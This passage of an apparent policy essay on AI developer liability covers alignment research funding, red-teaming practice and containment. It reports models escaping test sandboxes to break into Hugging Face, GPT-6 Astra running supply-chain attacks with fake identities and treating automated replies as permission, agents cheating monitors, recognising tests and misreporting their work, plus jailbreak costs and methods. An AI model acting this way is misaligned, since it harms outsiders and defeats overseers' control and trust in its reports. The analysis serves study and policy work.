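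Chen and colleagues measured each kind of misbehaviour with three to five benchmarks. They scored a new method on each benchmark by how much of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect result it closed. They then combined these scores using a geometric mean, so a method that failed to improve on just one benchmark scored zero overall. They also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

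The best method improved the model on all ten problems, including on an extra benchmark the agents never saw. It also usually worked in longer simulated conversations and on models up to 4.7 times as large. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise, so a developer that trains its model to pass a single well-known safety test may get little protection from doing so.

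Chen and colleagues also asked 28 human researchers for ideas. These researchers had an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety, and each had written a paper on at least one of the problems. They produced 30 ideas on seven of the ten problems, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

The humans and agents did not compete on equal terms, because the humans submitted an idea and never saw how it performed, while the agents could try again after every result. The agents' best score was the highest of roughly 150, so some of its lead was probably luck. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero, which made the agents' task easier. On the other four, the agents needed 8.6 hours on average. Specialists at a frontier laboratory might have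 had better ideas, given more time and a stronger incentive. Chen and colleagues treat the comparison as support for a division of labour in which humans choose what to measure, agents search for methods, and humans refine the promising ones.

The difference in cost is easier to interpret. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960, plus the cost of the graphics processors. A human researcher earned $150 an hour, or $1,200 for eight hours. At these prices, a developer has little reason to worry that its rivals will benefit from its findings.

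The prices would be higher for a commercial model, which costs more to train and test. In an early trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an unfinished version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. It tested more than 50 solutions, and the best used only about 2,400 training examples. The improved model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten problems, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. This is impressive, but the unfinished model had already had some alignment training, and Sonnet had been trying to raise the model's score on the same kind of audit.

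A monitor also found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents had resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. Others had copied a benchmark's format into their training data or tried to mislead the program that approved their plans. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported as successes came from the detected cheating, but they warn that an agent trying harder to avoid detection might evade the monitor. They did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

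Their experiments covered problems that benchmarks can measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) concerns research where no such measure exists, such as judging whether a new model is safe overall. Even if the agents don't sabotage the work, they may make systematic errors that neither they nor their human supervisors can recognise. The research would look convincing, and the developer would confidently release a dangerous model. That could be worse than finding no solution, since a developer that knows it has failed can still hold the model back.

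Research reduces risk only if the developer acts on it, so it would be useful to know how often findings change a release decision. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. That was a costly precaution, but it is not a case of researchers finding a fault inside a finished model and stopping its release. Such a case would be much stronger evidence for the value of interpretability research than another successful search for a planted fault.

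### Could it be negligent not to fund research?

A plaintiff's general claim that a reasonable developer would have spent more on research would probably fail the Hand test. In the earlier example, the project cost $40 million and would have saved any one developer only $25 million. A court would be unlikely to count the harm done by four competitors' models when deciding whether this developer had been careful, so it might well find the refusal to fund the project reasonable. No developer would then be negligent for not funding it, even though the project would benefit society.

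The plaintiff would do better with a narrower claim. Suppose that employees had noticed a model hiding its mistakes and had asked for $2 million to find out why, and that managers refused and released the model anyway. The plaintiff could then present the research as an investigation of a known danger, which is close to what the duty to test a product requires. The plaintiff could also claim that the developer failed to use a method that others had already published, such as the one for which Chen and colleagues have released their code. A developer that ignores an available, affordable method is in much the same position as the owner of the tugs without working radios.

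Developers will find it hard to deny that they knew research was needed. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) quotes the first of Anthropic's 88 risk factors, in which the company says its models have already behaved in "unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways". The company also says it tries to mitigate catastrophic risks but that "there can be no assurance that our efforts will be successful", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). Such warnings help protect a company from investors who later claim it misled them, but not from a stranger injured by one of its models. The stranger's lawyer could use the warnings to show that the harm was foreseeable.

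Causation is the bigger obstacle. The plaintiff must show that the research would probably have succeeded in time, that the developer would have used the result, and that using it would have prevented this injury. Suppose the chances are 50% that the research would have succeeded, 70% that the developer would then have used the result, and 80% that this would have prevented the injury. The chance that the research would have prevented the injury is only 28%, well below the required 50%. Even if all three chances were 80%, the combined chance would be just 51%.

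After an injury, an expert can test whether a missing filter would have prevented it, but nobody can test what three years of research would have found if the developer had done it. If another laboratory solved the problem through such research, the plaintiff can at least show that success was possible. But that solution may have come after the injury, or may not work on the defendant's model.

Some courts relax the rule on causation for patients. In *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), the highest court in Massachusetts upheld damages for a man whose doctor had failed to diagnose his stomach cancer, although the jury put his original chance of survival at 37.5%. His family received that percentage of the full damages. If courts applied the same approach to AI, the plaintiff with a 28% chance and a $10 million loss would receive $2.8 million. But the Massachusetts court limited its ruling to medical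 malpractice, where doctors can often estimate a patient's lost chance from records of similar patients. No such records exist for research projects that a company decided not to fund.

### What developers spend

The best public figure comes from Anthropic, which said in September 2026 that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week had gone to safety work (Soni, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*). For research carried out by AI itself, the share was 12%. Anthropic counted computing that advanced safety and capability equally as capability work, so the figures may be too low. The sample week was 13 to 20 July (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026).

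News reports disagree about what the figures mean. EconoTimes treats the 12% as the share of all research computing used by AI-led work, not the share used for safety. Ghaffary agrees with Soni that between 6% and 12% went to safety, depending on the kind of research, but calls that use safety monitoring in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. If that description is right, some of the computing may have gone to watching agents at work rather than learning how to align them.

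Anthropic's computing and infrastructure expenses were $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, The Indian Express reports. If all of that had paid for research, and if the July week was typical, safety work would have used about $540 million of computing in those six months. The actual amount must be well below that, because much of the spending pays for running Claude for customers. Salaries would be an additional expense.

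The 6% figure covers one week at one company, which decided for itself what counted as safety. It doesn't measure how many people work on safety, what they earn, or how they divide their time between interpretability, alignment training and classifiers. Outsiders may eventually be able to check such figures. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal data, partly so that they can monitor measures like this one. METR's experience suggests that the public may see only part of what those evaluators learn.

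A developer's promise to put resources into alignment research is weak evidence that it will do so. In July 2023 OpenAI said that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on the alignment of superintelligent systems. The company disbanded the team less than a year later, and *Fortune* reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team never received the promised share.

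In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, AI writer Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic is downplaying how much it would pay for safety. It may be doing so partly because investors are wary of a company that volunteers for costs its competitors avoid. He also takes the filing to mean that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators even if its competitors don't, but will slow its development only if the whole industry does. Slowing down is expensive and helps competitors, so a company in this position may prefer to pay for research, which can produce results it can use.

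### Evidence from other industries

Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, compared American manufacturers facing different liability costs. At low and moderate levels, higher liability costs were associated with more product research and more new products. At very high levels, the effect was negative. For a company with average liability costs, liability raised research spending relative to sales by about 15%.

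The link was stronger for research on products than for research on manufacturing processes. This fits the idea that design-defect suits caused the link, since a company can respond to such suits by improving its designs. But Viscusi and Moore measured product research in general, so some of the extra money may have gone to features unrelated to safety.

Two studies by Galasso and Luo found different effects of liability on innovation. *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017) found that after states limited the liability of doctors and hospitals, patents for medical devices fell, most clearly in fields where malpractice claims were common. A likely explanation is that doctors who are less likely to be sued are less willing to pay for devices that reduce the risk of injury.

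The second study, *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), looked at medical implants. In the late 1980s, jaw implants made by Vitek, a small company, began to fail. Vitek went bankrupt, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a material for the implants. DuPont won nearly all the cases but spent heavily on its defence. It and other large suppliers then stopped selling materials for permanent implants, which had earned them little. Patents for implants fell by about a third compared with those for other medical devices, while the suppliers' own patenting hardly changed.

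The companies facing liability in Viscusi and Moore's study could redesign their products and profit from the improvement. DuPont could do little to make a jaw implant safer, so its best response was to leave the market. AI developers are usually more like the companies in the study, because they control how their models are trained and earn large revenues from them. But a developer that sells cheap access to a small company building, say, a medical chatbot may be more like DuPont. If the developer had to pay damages that the small company couldn't, it might refuse such customers instead of studying how to make their products safer.

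*Risk-Mitigating Technologies* (Galasso and Luo 2021) comes closest to measuring safety research. In late 2009, newspapers reported that American hospitals had given patients excessive radiation during CT scans. Scanner manufacturers then patented more ways of reducing radiation and brought more new scanners to market than makers of comparable equipment did. Lawsuits may have contributed, but Galasso and Luo attribute the change mainly to buyers' greater awareness of the danger. Hospitals were willing to pay for safer scanners. AI developers will face less pressure from customers when the people at risk are strangers to those customers.

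None of these studies addresses the main difficulty in the $40 million example. A manufacturer can patent a safer scanner and charge competitors for using the invention, but alignment methods are often published in free papers or kept secret, and it would be hard to detect a rival using one in training. Manufacturers also faced enough claims to learn roughly what a dangerous design would cost them, whereas AI developers are still waiting for the first judgments. If AI follows the pattern that Viscusi and Moore found, modest liability should increase research, but their results don't show how much liability would be too much for this industry.

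Congress responded to the implant cases in 1998 with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, which protects suppliers of materials from most suits over finished implants but leaves implant makers liable. A similar rule for AI would need to distinguish between a developer that only supplies a component and one whose model determines how the finished product behaves. Most frontier model developers would have trouble claiming that they only supply a component.

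## Red-teaming before release

A new model will probably have faults that nobody knows about, however much alignment research its developer has done. In red-teaming, people or programs look for ways to make a system cause harm, so that the developer can fix the faults they find before release. The name comes from war games in which a "red team" plays the enemy.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models. "We try really hard to get the answers out," says Xander Davies, who leads a red team there. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a system that at first refused to explain how to make a lethal mixture, but gave AISI's testers a full recipe after an automated attack.

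Red-teaming differs from benchmark testing because red-teamers adapt to the model's answers, for example by trying something else after a refusal. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions, so it is good for comparing models. On one virology benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scores about 61%, compared with 21.6% for human experts.

A test of dangerous capabilities measures what a model could do without safeguards. AISI spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the model ran without its safeguards, that no security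 staff were watching the network, and that a configuration error gave the model a better starting position than AISI had intended. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model exploited a flaw in a common browser's JavaScript engine, but here too the conditions were easier, because the testers had disabled one of the browser's main defences. Developers can use such results to judge how strong their safeguards need to be, but the results don't measure how well the existing safeguards work.

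An audit checks a developer's claims and procedures against a standard, and might examine whether the company did the red-teaming it promised. But people use "audit" loosely, and the "auditing" exercise in which four teams looked for a planted fault was closer to red-teaming.

### One exercise from start to finish

OpenAI asked outsiders to test GPT-6.2 Astra for biological dangers before releasing it on 17 November 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives dates and results from the assessment, which combined benchmarks with questioning by experts.

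Companies that make DNA to order screen the orders for dangerous sequences. SecureBio used an automated test to see whether the model would help a customer evade this screening, and its virologists questioned the model by hand about other high-risk subjects. OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance out of the model, but SecureBio chose its own methods.

SecureBio received several versions of the same model on 26 October. Some had all the safeguards customers would get. Another had the biological classifiers switched off, so any refusal had to come from the model itself. A third, which OpenAI did not release, had no biological safeguards. It scored 69.8% on the screening task, slightly below GPT-6 Astra's 72.8%, so the model had a real capability for the safeguards to contain.

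SecureBio then found that the versions with full safeguards refused every request. With the classifiers off, the model refused only 2.1% of requests, whereas earlier OpenAI models had refused all of them. The model sometimes replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and kept helping, but SecureBio thought an attacker could still learn something from that help.

It told OpenAI on 30 October. On 6 November, OpenAI supplied a repaired version that refused every request even with the classifiers off. SecureBio delivered its final report on Friday 13 November, and OpenAI released the model the following Tuesday.

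If OpenAI had provided only the finished product, SecureBio would have seen nothing but refusals and missed the fault. The fault mattered because attackers sometimes get past classifiers, and developers may switch them off for approved customers. Red-teaming is therefore much more informative if testers can examine each layer of protection separately.

The retest is weaker evidence than the jump from 2.1% to 100% suggests, because SecureBio used the same benchmark that had exposed the problem. A developer can train a model to refuse one kind of request without making it refuse similar ones. A better retest would add requests that the developer has never seen, and harmless ones to check that the fix has not made the model useless to ordinary biologists. OpenAI partly addressed this problem in its own tests of GPT-6 Astra. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), half the prompts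 in OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreaks came from an automated attacker that the company had not used to train the model.

The timetable also left OpenAI little time to respond to any problems in the final report. SecureBio's early warning came 18 days before the launch, but if a serious problem had emerged on the last day, OpenAI would have had to decide quickly whether to postpone or take the risk.

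### What a clean result proves

If a model never fails in 1,000 independent trials that resemble ordinary use, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.3%. A model with that failure rate would pass all 1,000 trials only about 5% of the time (0.997^1000 ≈ 0.05), and a model with a higher rate would do so less often. Dividing three by the number of trials gives a quick estimate of the bound when there are no failures.

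If customers then use the model 100 million times, a 0.3% failure rate would produce 300,000 failures. The actual number may be much lower, but the test can't rule out 300,000. To bring the bound down to 100 failures, the testers would need three million trials without a failure. Three million short chats may be affordable, but three million runs at $168 each, the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on AISI's simulated network, would cost $504 million.

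Real tests have the same limits. Apollo Research gave GPT-6 Astra a simulated research task and told it what harm inaccurate data would do. The model falsified nothing in 20,000 runs. That puts an upper bound of 0.015% on the failure rate, or 15,000 failures in 100 million uses, but only for this task with this warning. Without the warning, the model falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs.

In OpenAI's simulation of internal coding work, its monitor flagged 34 of 54,218 tasks for serious misbehaviour by Astra, such as deleting data without permission. At that rate, 100 million tasks would produce about 63,000 flags. OpenAI warns that staff and customers use the model differently, so this figure is only illustrative.

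The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. A thousand rewordings of one question may reveal little more than the original did.

A test that finds no faults is even weaker evidence of safety against attackers, because they choose their inputs. If only one prompt in ten million triggers a fault, a thousand randomly chosen prompts would have about a 0.01% chance of finding it, and ordinary customers would rarely encounter it. But an attacker who finds the prompt can trigger the fault every time and post the prompt online for others to use. Developers can learn almost nothing about this danger from the average failure rate in ordinary use.

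Attackers can also keep trying. In OpenAI's automated tests of instructions hidden in documents and web pages, resistance rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra. If attempts were independent and failed at these rates, an attacker would need about 18 attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once at the old rate, and about 330 at the new one. This is a real improvement, but a program can easily make 330 attempts.

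Some testers report how often an attacker succeeds when allowed many attempts. Gray Swan, a company that builds automated attack tools, tried 1,810 selected attacks on Astra. It estimated that an attacker allowed 15 attempts in each scenario would succeed 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Measuring the effort to break a safeguard

A determined attacker usually gets past a model's safeguards eventually, so measuring how much time, money and skill this takes is more useful than testing whether it is possible. Red-teamers record how long they need to find a method that works reliably, and developers can see whether the next version takes longer to break.

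In December 2025, AISI reported that the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, about a fortyfold increase, according to the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that the two models came out six months apart. But every system AISI had tested was still vulnerable to some attack. In May 2026, The Star reported that Davies's team had recently needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest version of ChatGPT.

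These figures can hide large differences in how hard a single model is to break on different subjects. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's red-teaming, the speaker says that one model took about five hours to break on a narrow set of biological requests, but far less on other harmful subjects. He attributes improvements in resistance to spending on classifiers and training, not to models becoming more capable. A developer therefore can't expect its next model to be harder to break unless it pays for that work. Someone injured because the model helped with a less protected subject could ask why the company had protected only biology.

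In July 2026, FAR.AI, a research organisation, estimated what an attacker would have to spend to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026)). It found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were much cheaper to break. The costs differed by more than a hundredfold, which implies about $140 or less for the weakest model. A plaintiff suing over one of the weaker models could use this comparison to show that stronger safeguards were feasible.

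The cost of an attack can fall quickly, however. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports that a universal jailbreak has since gotten GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. This doesn't contradict FAR.AI's result, which covered only attacks below a certain cost. But once someone publishes a working method, others can use it for almost nothing. Automation also lowers the cost. In February 2026, AISI announced a program that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A developer needs to repeat its measurements after release as new attacks appear.

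How hard a model's safeguards should be to break depends on the attacker. Safeguards that take six hours of skilled work to break would probably stop a curious teenager, but not a gang that expects to steal millions of dollars. Raising the effort required from ten minutes to six hours might deter 99% of would-be attackers but prevent much less than 99% of the harm, since the most determined attackers may also be the most dangerous.

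### AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra

Some red-teaming looks for harm that a model causes without anyone asking for it. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, AISI tested whether the model would launch a supply-chain attack, inserting malicious code into software that third parties rely on. It gave Astra simulated hacking exercises that were very hard to solve and in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. AISI had designed the exercises after real incidents in which models attacked open-source software.

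Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5 completed none, though AISI gave it fewer tests. Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and posted comments disputing accurate security reviews. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

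Other language models simulated every response, so no real system was at risk. AISI ran Astra without the classifiers that normally block such activity. The 29.2% therefore describes how the model behaves when it has failed at a hard task, has found a forbidden shortcut and meets no outside barrier. It does not estimate how often the public product attacks anyone. The result shows developers how much they rely on the classifiers to prevent attacks. Since the figure counts completed attacks, part of Astra's lead over Sol may reflect greater skill rather than a greater tendency to attack.

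The system card OpenAI published when it released Astra gives a lower figure of 12% (60 of 499 runs), perhaps because AISI had not finished testing or later counted differently. The card also reports that the number fell to 2 of 500 when AISI stated more explicitly that the internet was off limits. Writing clearer instructions takes almost no effort, so a business that gave an agent vague ones might be held partly at fault for the damage.

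OpenAI's own tests had suggested the opposite. In one, OpenAI gave the models extremely difficult hacking problems and planted an easier target outside the area they were allowed to attack. Sol made a substantial attack on the forbidden target 55.4% of the time, while Astra never did. A company that relied on this test alone would have concluded that Astra was much less likely than Sol to attack outsiders. AISI's results suggest that this depends on the situation, so developers have good reason to hire testers who design their own tests.

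### When a model recognises the test

Models may behave better when they suspect they are being tested, as o3 and o4-mini did, and this problem has grown as models have improved. In an experimental OpenAI training run in 2025, the rate at which the model showed signs of recognising tests rose from 2% to 20.6%.

Newer models often show higher rates of test recognition. Apollo found that GPT-6 Astra mentioned the possibility of a test in its reasoning in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at comparable settings, and in 50.6% at its own highest setting. Apollo concluded that GPT-6 Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment, partly because of these mentions and partly because Apollo had only three days for the work. GPT-6.2 Astra showed still more signs of test recognition, according to the passages of OpenAI's November system card that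 Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

These figures are based only on what a model writes. A model might recognise a test without mentioning it, and Astra writes less than Sol does that would be evidence against it.

A model that recognizes a test may also behave worse in it than it would in real use. Astra often considered whether AISI's environment was a simulation, and it sometimes noticed real mistakes in it. If Astra attacked only because it had correctly concluded that nobody could get hurt, AISI's results would be much weaker evidence of what it would do to a real company. But OpenAI points out that in earlier incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of the real world as simulated before attacking them. A model that attacks only when it believes nothing is real could therefore still harm real people.

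Developers can make it harder for a model to recognise a test by making the test more realistic. To simulate internal coding work, OpenAI took past tasks from its own staff and had Astra redo the last step. An automated judge compared each simulation with the original and mistook the simulation for the real one 42.6% of the time, where random guessing would give 50%. Even so, Astra's reasoning suggested that it recognised a test in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol.

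OpenAI also compared the models on only the tasks in which neither mentioned a test. Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is evidence that the improvement was not simply Astra behaving better when it recognised a test, although the models may have recognised some tests without saying so.

### What testing costs

Developers can use their own staff, hire outside evaluators, offer bounties or automate the attacks. The table gives examples of what each approach requires.

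| Method | Example | Time and money |
|---|---|---|
| Outside specialists | SecureBio's assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra | 18 days from first access to final report |
| Brief outside test | Apollo's assessment of GPT-6 Astra | Three days, two of them with the model's reasoning visible |
| Expert attackers | AISI's jailbreak of ChatGPT | About six hours to get hacking tips |
| Bounty | Anthropic's prototype classifiers | More than 3,000 hours by outsiders, with prizes of up to $15,000 |
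| Automated runs | GPT-6.2 Astra on AISI's simulated network | Five months to build the network, then about 15 hours and $168 per run |

Internal teams can start early and test every version, but they share the company's assumptions and work for managers who want to launch. Ten people working 40 hours a week for three weeks would cost $180,000 at $150 an hour, the rate Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers.

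Outside evaluators are more independent, but they need time to learn the system and may receive it late. Apollo tested a nearly final version of Astra, so its results could not cover any later changes. Earlier testing would give the developer more time to fix problems, but the tested model would differ more from the one it sold.

A developer that offers a bounty pays only for successful attacks. Paying outsiders $150 an hour for the 3,000 hours they spent on Anthropic's prototype would have cost $450,000. However, a company may not want to give strangers a reason to search for weapons recipes. *GPT 5.5*, an earlier review by Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI as limiting a bounty for universal jailbreaks to researchers it had selected.

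Automated testing costs little per attempt but a lot to prepare. Twelve runs at $168 come to about $2,000, which is trivial beside five months of engineering. Someone also has to read the results. AISI found that models had cheated in all of its tests of cyber capabilities, so a score can mislead anyone who does not check how the model earned it. Testers who economise on computing may underestimate a model too, because AISI found that models solve harder tasks when allowed more of it. (Tests of this kind can themselves injure outsiders, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.)

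Delaying a release may cost far more than the red-teaming itself. Suppose a new model would bring in $3 million a day in extra profit. Waiting 18 days for an evaluator would cost $54 million, unless the company could use the time for other launch preparations. Under the Hand test, a $500,000 exercise to prevent a $5 billion harm is worth its cost if it cuts the chance of the harm by more than 0.01 percentage points. If the exercise also causes that $54 million delay, it has to cut the chance by about 1.1 points. A court should therefore be quicker to fault a developer for skipping a test that it could have run alongside its other preparations than for refusing to postpone a launch. Once a test has found a serious flaw, though, the developer knows of the danger, and postponement becomes much easier to justify.

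### Two release decisions

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, even though some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. Automated evaluations looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery. After the release, it found that the model praised and agreed with users far too readily, and it began to withdraw the update within days. It later admitted that releasing the update had been the wrong decision.

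The testers had noticed a real problem, but they had only an impression, and the numbers were favourable. Someone could have measured the problem by giving the old and new versions the same bad ideas and counting how often each approved. This test would have taken little effort, and it would have measured the same tendency that Arizona now blames for overwhelming ChatGPT's safeguards.

In September 2026, OpenAI paused the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Internal tests found that the model sometimes continued with a task without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The model had become less likely to give up when a task was difficult,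 but OpenAI had to weigh this improvement against the danger that it would persist with things nobody had authorised.

The two decisions differ partly because OpenAI had measured the second fault, but its circumstances had also changed. By September 2026 its agents had attacked Hugging Face, it faced many lawsuits, and AISI's results for GPT-6 Astra were about to become public. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* also mentions incidents involving American and Australian government websites. Another release that went wrong would have been much more expensive than the GPT-4o update, so the decision is not clear evidence that testers would now have more influence in quieter times.

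OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a more formal procedure, in which a model must pass one safety review before the company's staff can use it for practical work and another before it reaches customers. An internal advisory group may examine these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board provides oversight. The company acknowledges that the requirements slow its releases.

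OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, about seven weeks after news broke that it had shelved GPT-6.1. It reported that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when describing its work. Inaccurate reporting had been one of the reasons for holding back GPT-6.1. OpenAI may have found the fault milder in the new model, or trusted its monitoring to catch the worst cases. Someone injured because GPT-6.2 failed to report a problem would want to know why OpenAI released it with a kind of fault that had helped to stop the release of GPT-6.1.

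## Safeguards during training, testing and internal use

Red-teaming can stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model, but the model can harm third parties before the developer decides whether to release it. During training, the model runs code and uses tools. Testers then give it harder tasks, and staff may use it on the company's own systems. If the model gains internet access from any of these computers, it can damage third parties' systems.

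Some tests increase the risk that a model will break into other people's computers. To find out how well a model can hack, testers must give it hacking tasks, and they usually switch off the safeguards that would make it refuse. They may also let it work for much longer than a customer could. The test environment is then the main barrier between the model and outside computers, and nobody yet knows how well the model can get through it.

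Training can also teach a model to break out of its restrictions. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent gained access to the original, copied it and earned a reward, which made similar shortcuts more likely later.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and other models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. One of the others, a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never intended to release, did most of the damage. For the test, OpenAI turned off the classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests from customers. The models also lacked the standing instructions and the automatic review of risky actions that OpenAI uses in its products.

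Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access. But the agents shared an internal service for downloading software, and some of them used it to exchange messages and then to get online. There they found login details that users of Hugging Face and other services had accidentally exposed. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's production systems. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 of the server processes that handle datasets, obtained more credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

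Hugging Face found the intrusion itself. On 16 July it announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the attack. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking about its own data. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI to agents that were attacking its internal systems. On 20 July, nine days after the first break-in, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and realised that the two companies were probably investigating the same attack.

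OpenAI had received several earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and the staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym run but advised that the run could continue. On 4 July the agents' activity took the download service offline, and staff then discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. The staff closed the weaknesses they knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. The next day, agents got back on the internet through a weakness nobody had known about.

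The published accounts count different things. Hugging Face's reconstruction, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July and refers to a single "agent". METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the main message board, more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents that joined the attack. Hugging Face worked from its own logs and a server the agents used on the way in, while METR could read the agents' messages and reasoning. The reconstruction's dates include preparations. The activity inside Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, which adds that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets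 apparently linked to hacking tests.

The accounts also disagree about the agents' motive. Hugging Face believed the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, but METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They could already produce the right answers, but thought the scorer would check how they had obtained them. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never implemented such a check. If METR is right, locking away the answers would not have prevented the attack.

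METR's explanation is probably better because METR had access to the agents' reasoning, but its investigation had limits. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read the records. OpenAI could redact the report, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report notes.

### Other escapes

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests. In June, OpenAI's agents reached Australian government websites, including a portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* says California accuses the agents of accessing non-public data there.

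On 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, an agent in a training run got out of its environment and contacted an outside chatbot. California alleges that OpenAI noticed within minutes but that the run continued for two more hours before human reviewers intervened.

The full number of such incidents is unclear. California says OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had made only 27 incidents public. IBTimes UK points out that the larger figure is not a count of successful attacks.

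### Containing the model

The Hugging Face attack was possible because a shared service connected the agents to one another and, indirectly, to the internet. OpenAI now requires high-risk code to run inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that isolates a program from the real one. Two independent sets of network controls surround the virtual machine, so if an agent finds an unknown flaw in one, the other should still stop it. OpenAI also rebuilt the systems its agents had compromised and removed the download service from the test environment. The removal is a continuing inconvenience for researchers, who had used the service to give agents the software they needed.

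Limits on internet access are meant to keep an escaped agent from reaching outsiders. OpenAI is allowing outgoing connections only to approved destinations and cutting high-risk runs off from the live internet. Some of these runs may use stored copies of web pages instead, so engineers have to prepare the material for each task in advance.

Cutting off the internet can backfire if a task still depends on it. In May, an agent tried to break through the restrictions because it could not open the online files for a spreadsheet task. Something similar happened in July. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, some of which may be impossible, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The longer OpenAI let agents work, the more likely they were to join the board.

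Developers could avoid some of this by checking that tasks are possible and by rewarding agents that correctly report an impossible task. Removing every unsolved task would take almost no effort, but it would also remove the hardest tasks, which best measure how far a new model has advanced.

Testers can't leave every safeguard on, because a classifier that blocks hacking requests would also block ExploitGym's tasks, and the developer would learn little about the model's hacking skill. Other safeguards interfere less with testing. In a test after the incident, OpenAI found that the models' tendency to attack computers outside their task could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and supporting software of its commercial products. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in the attack.

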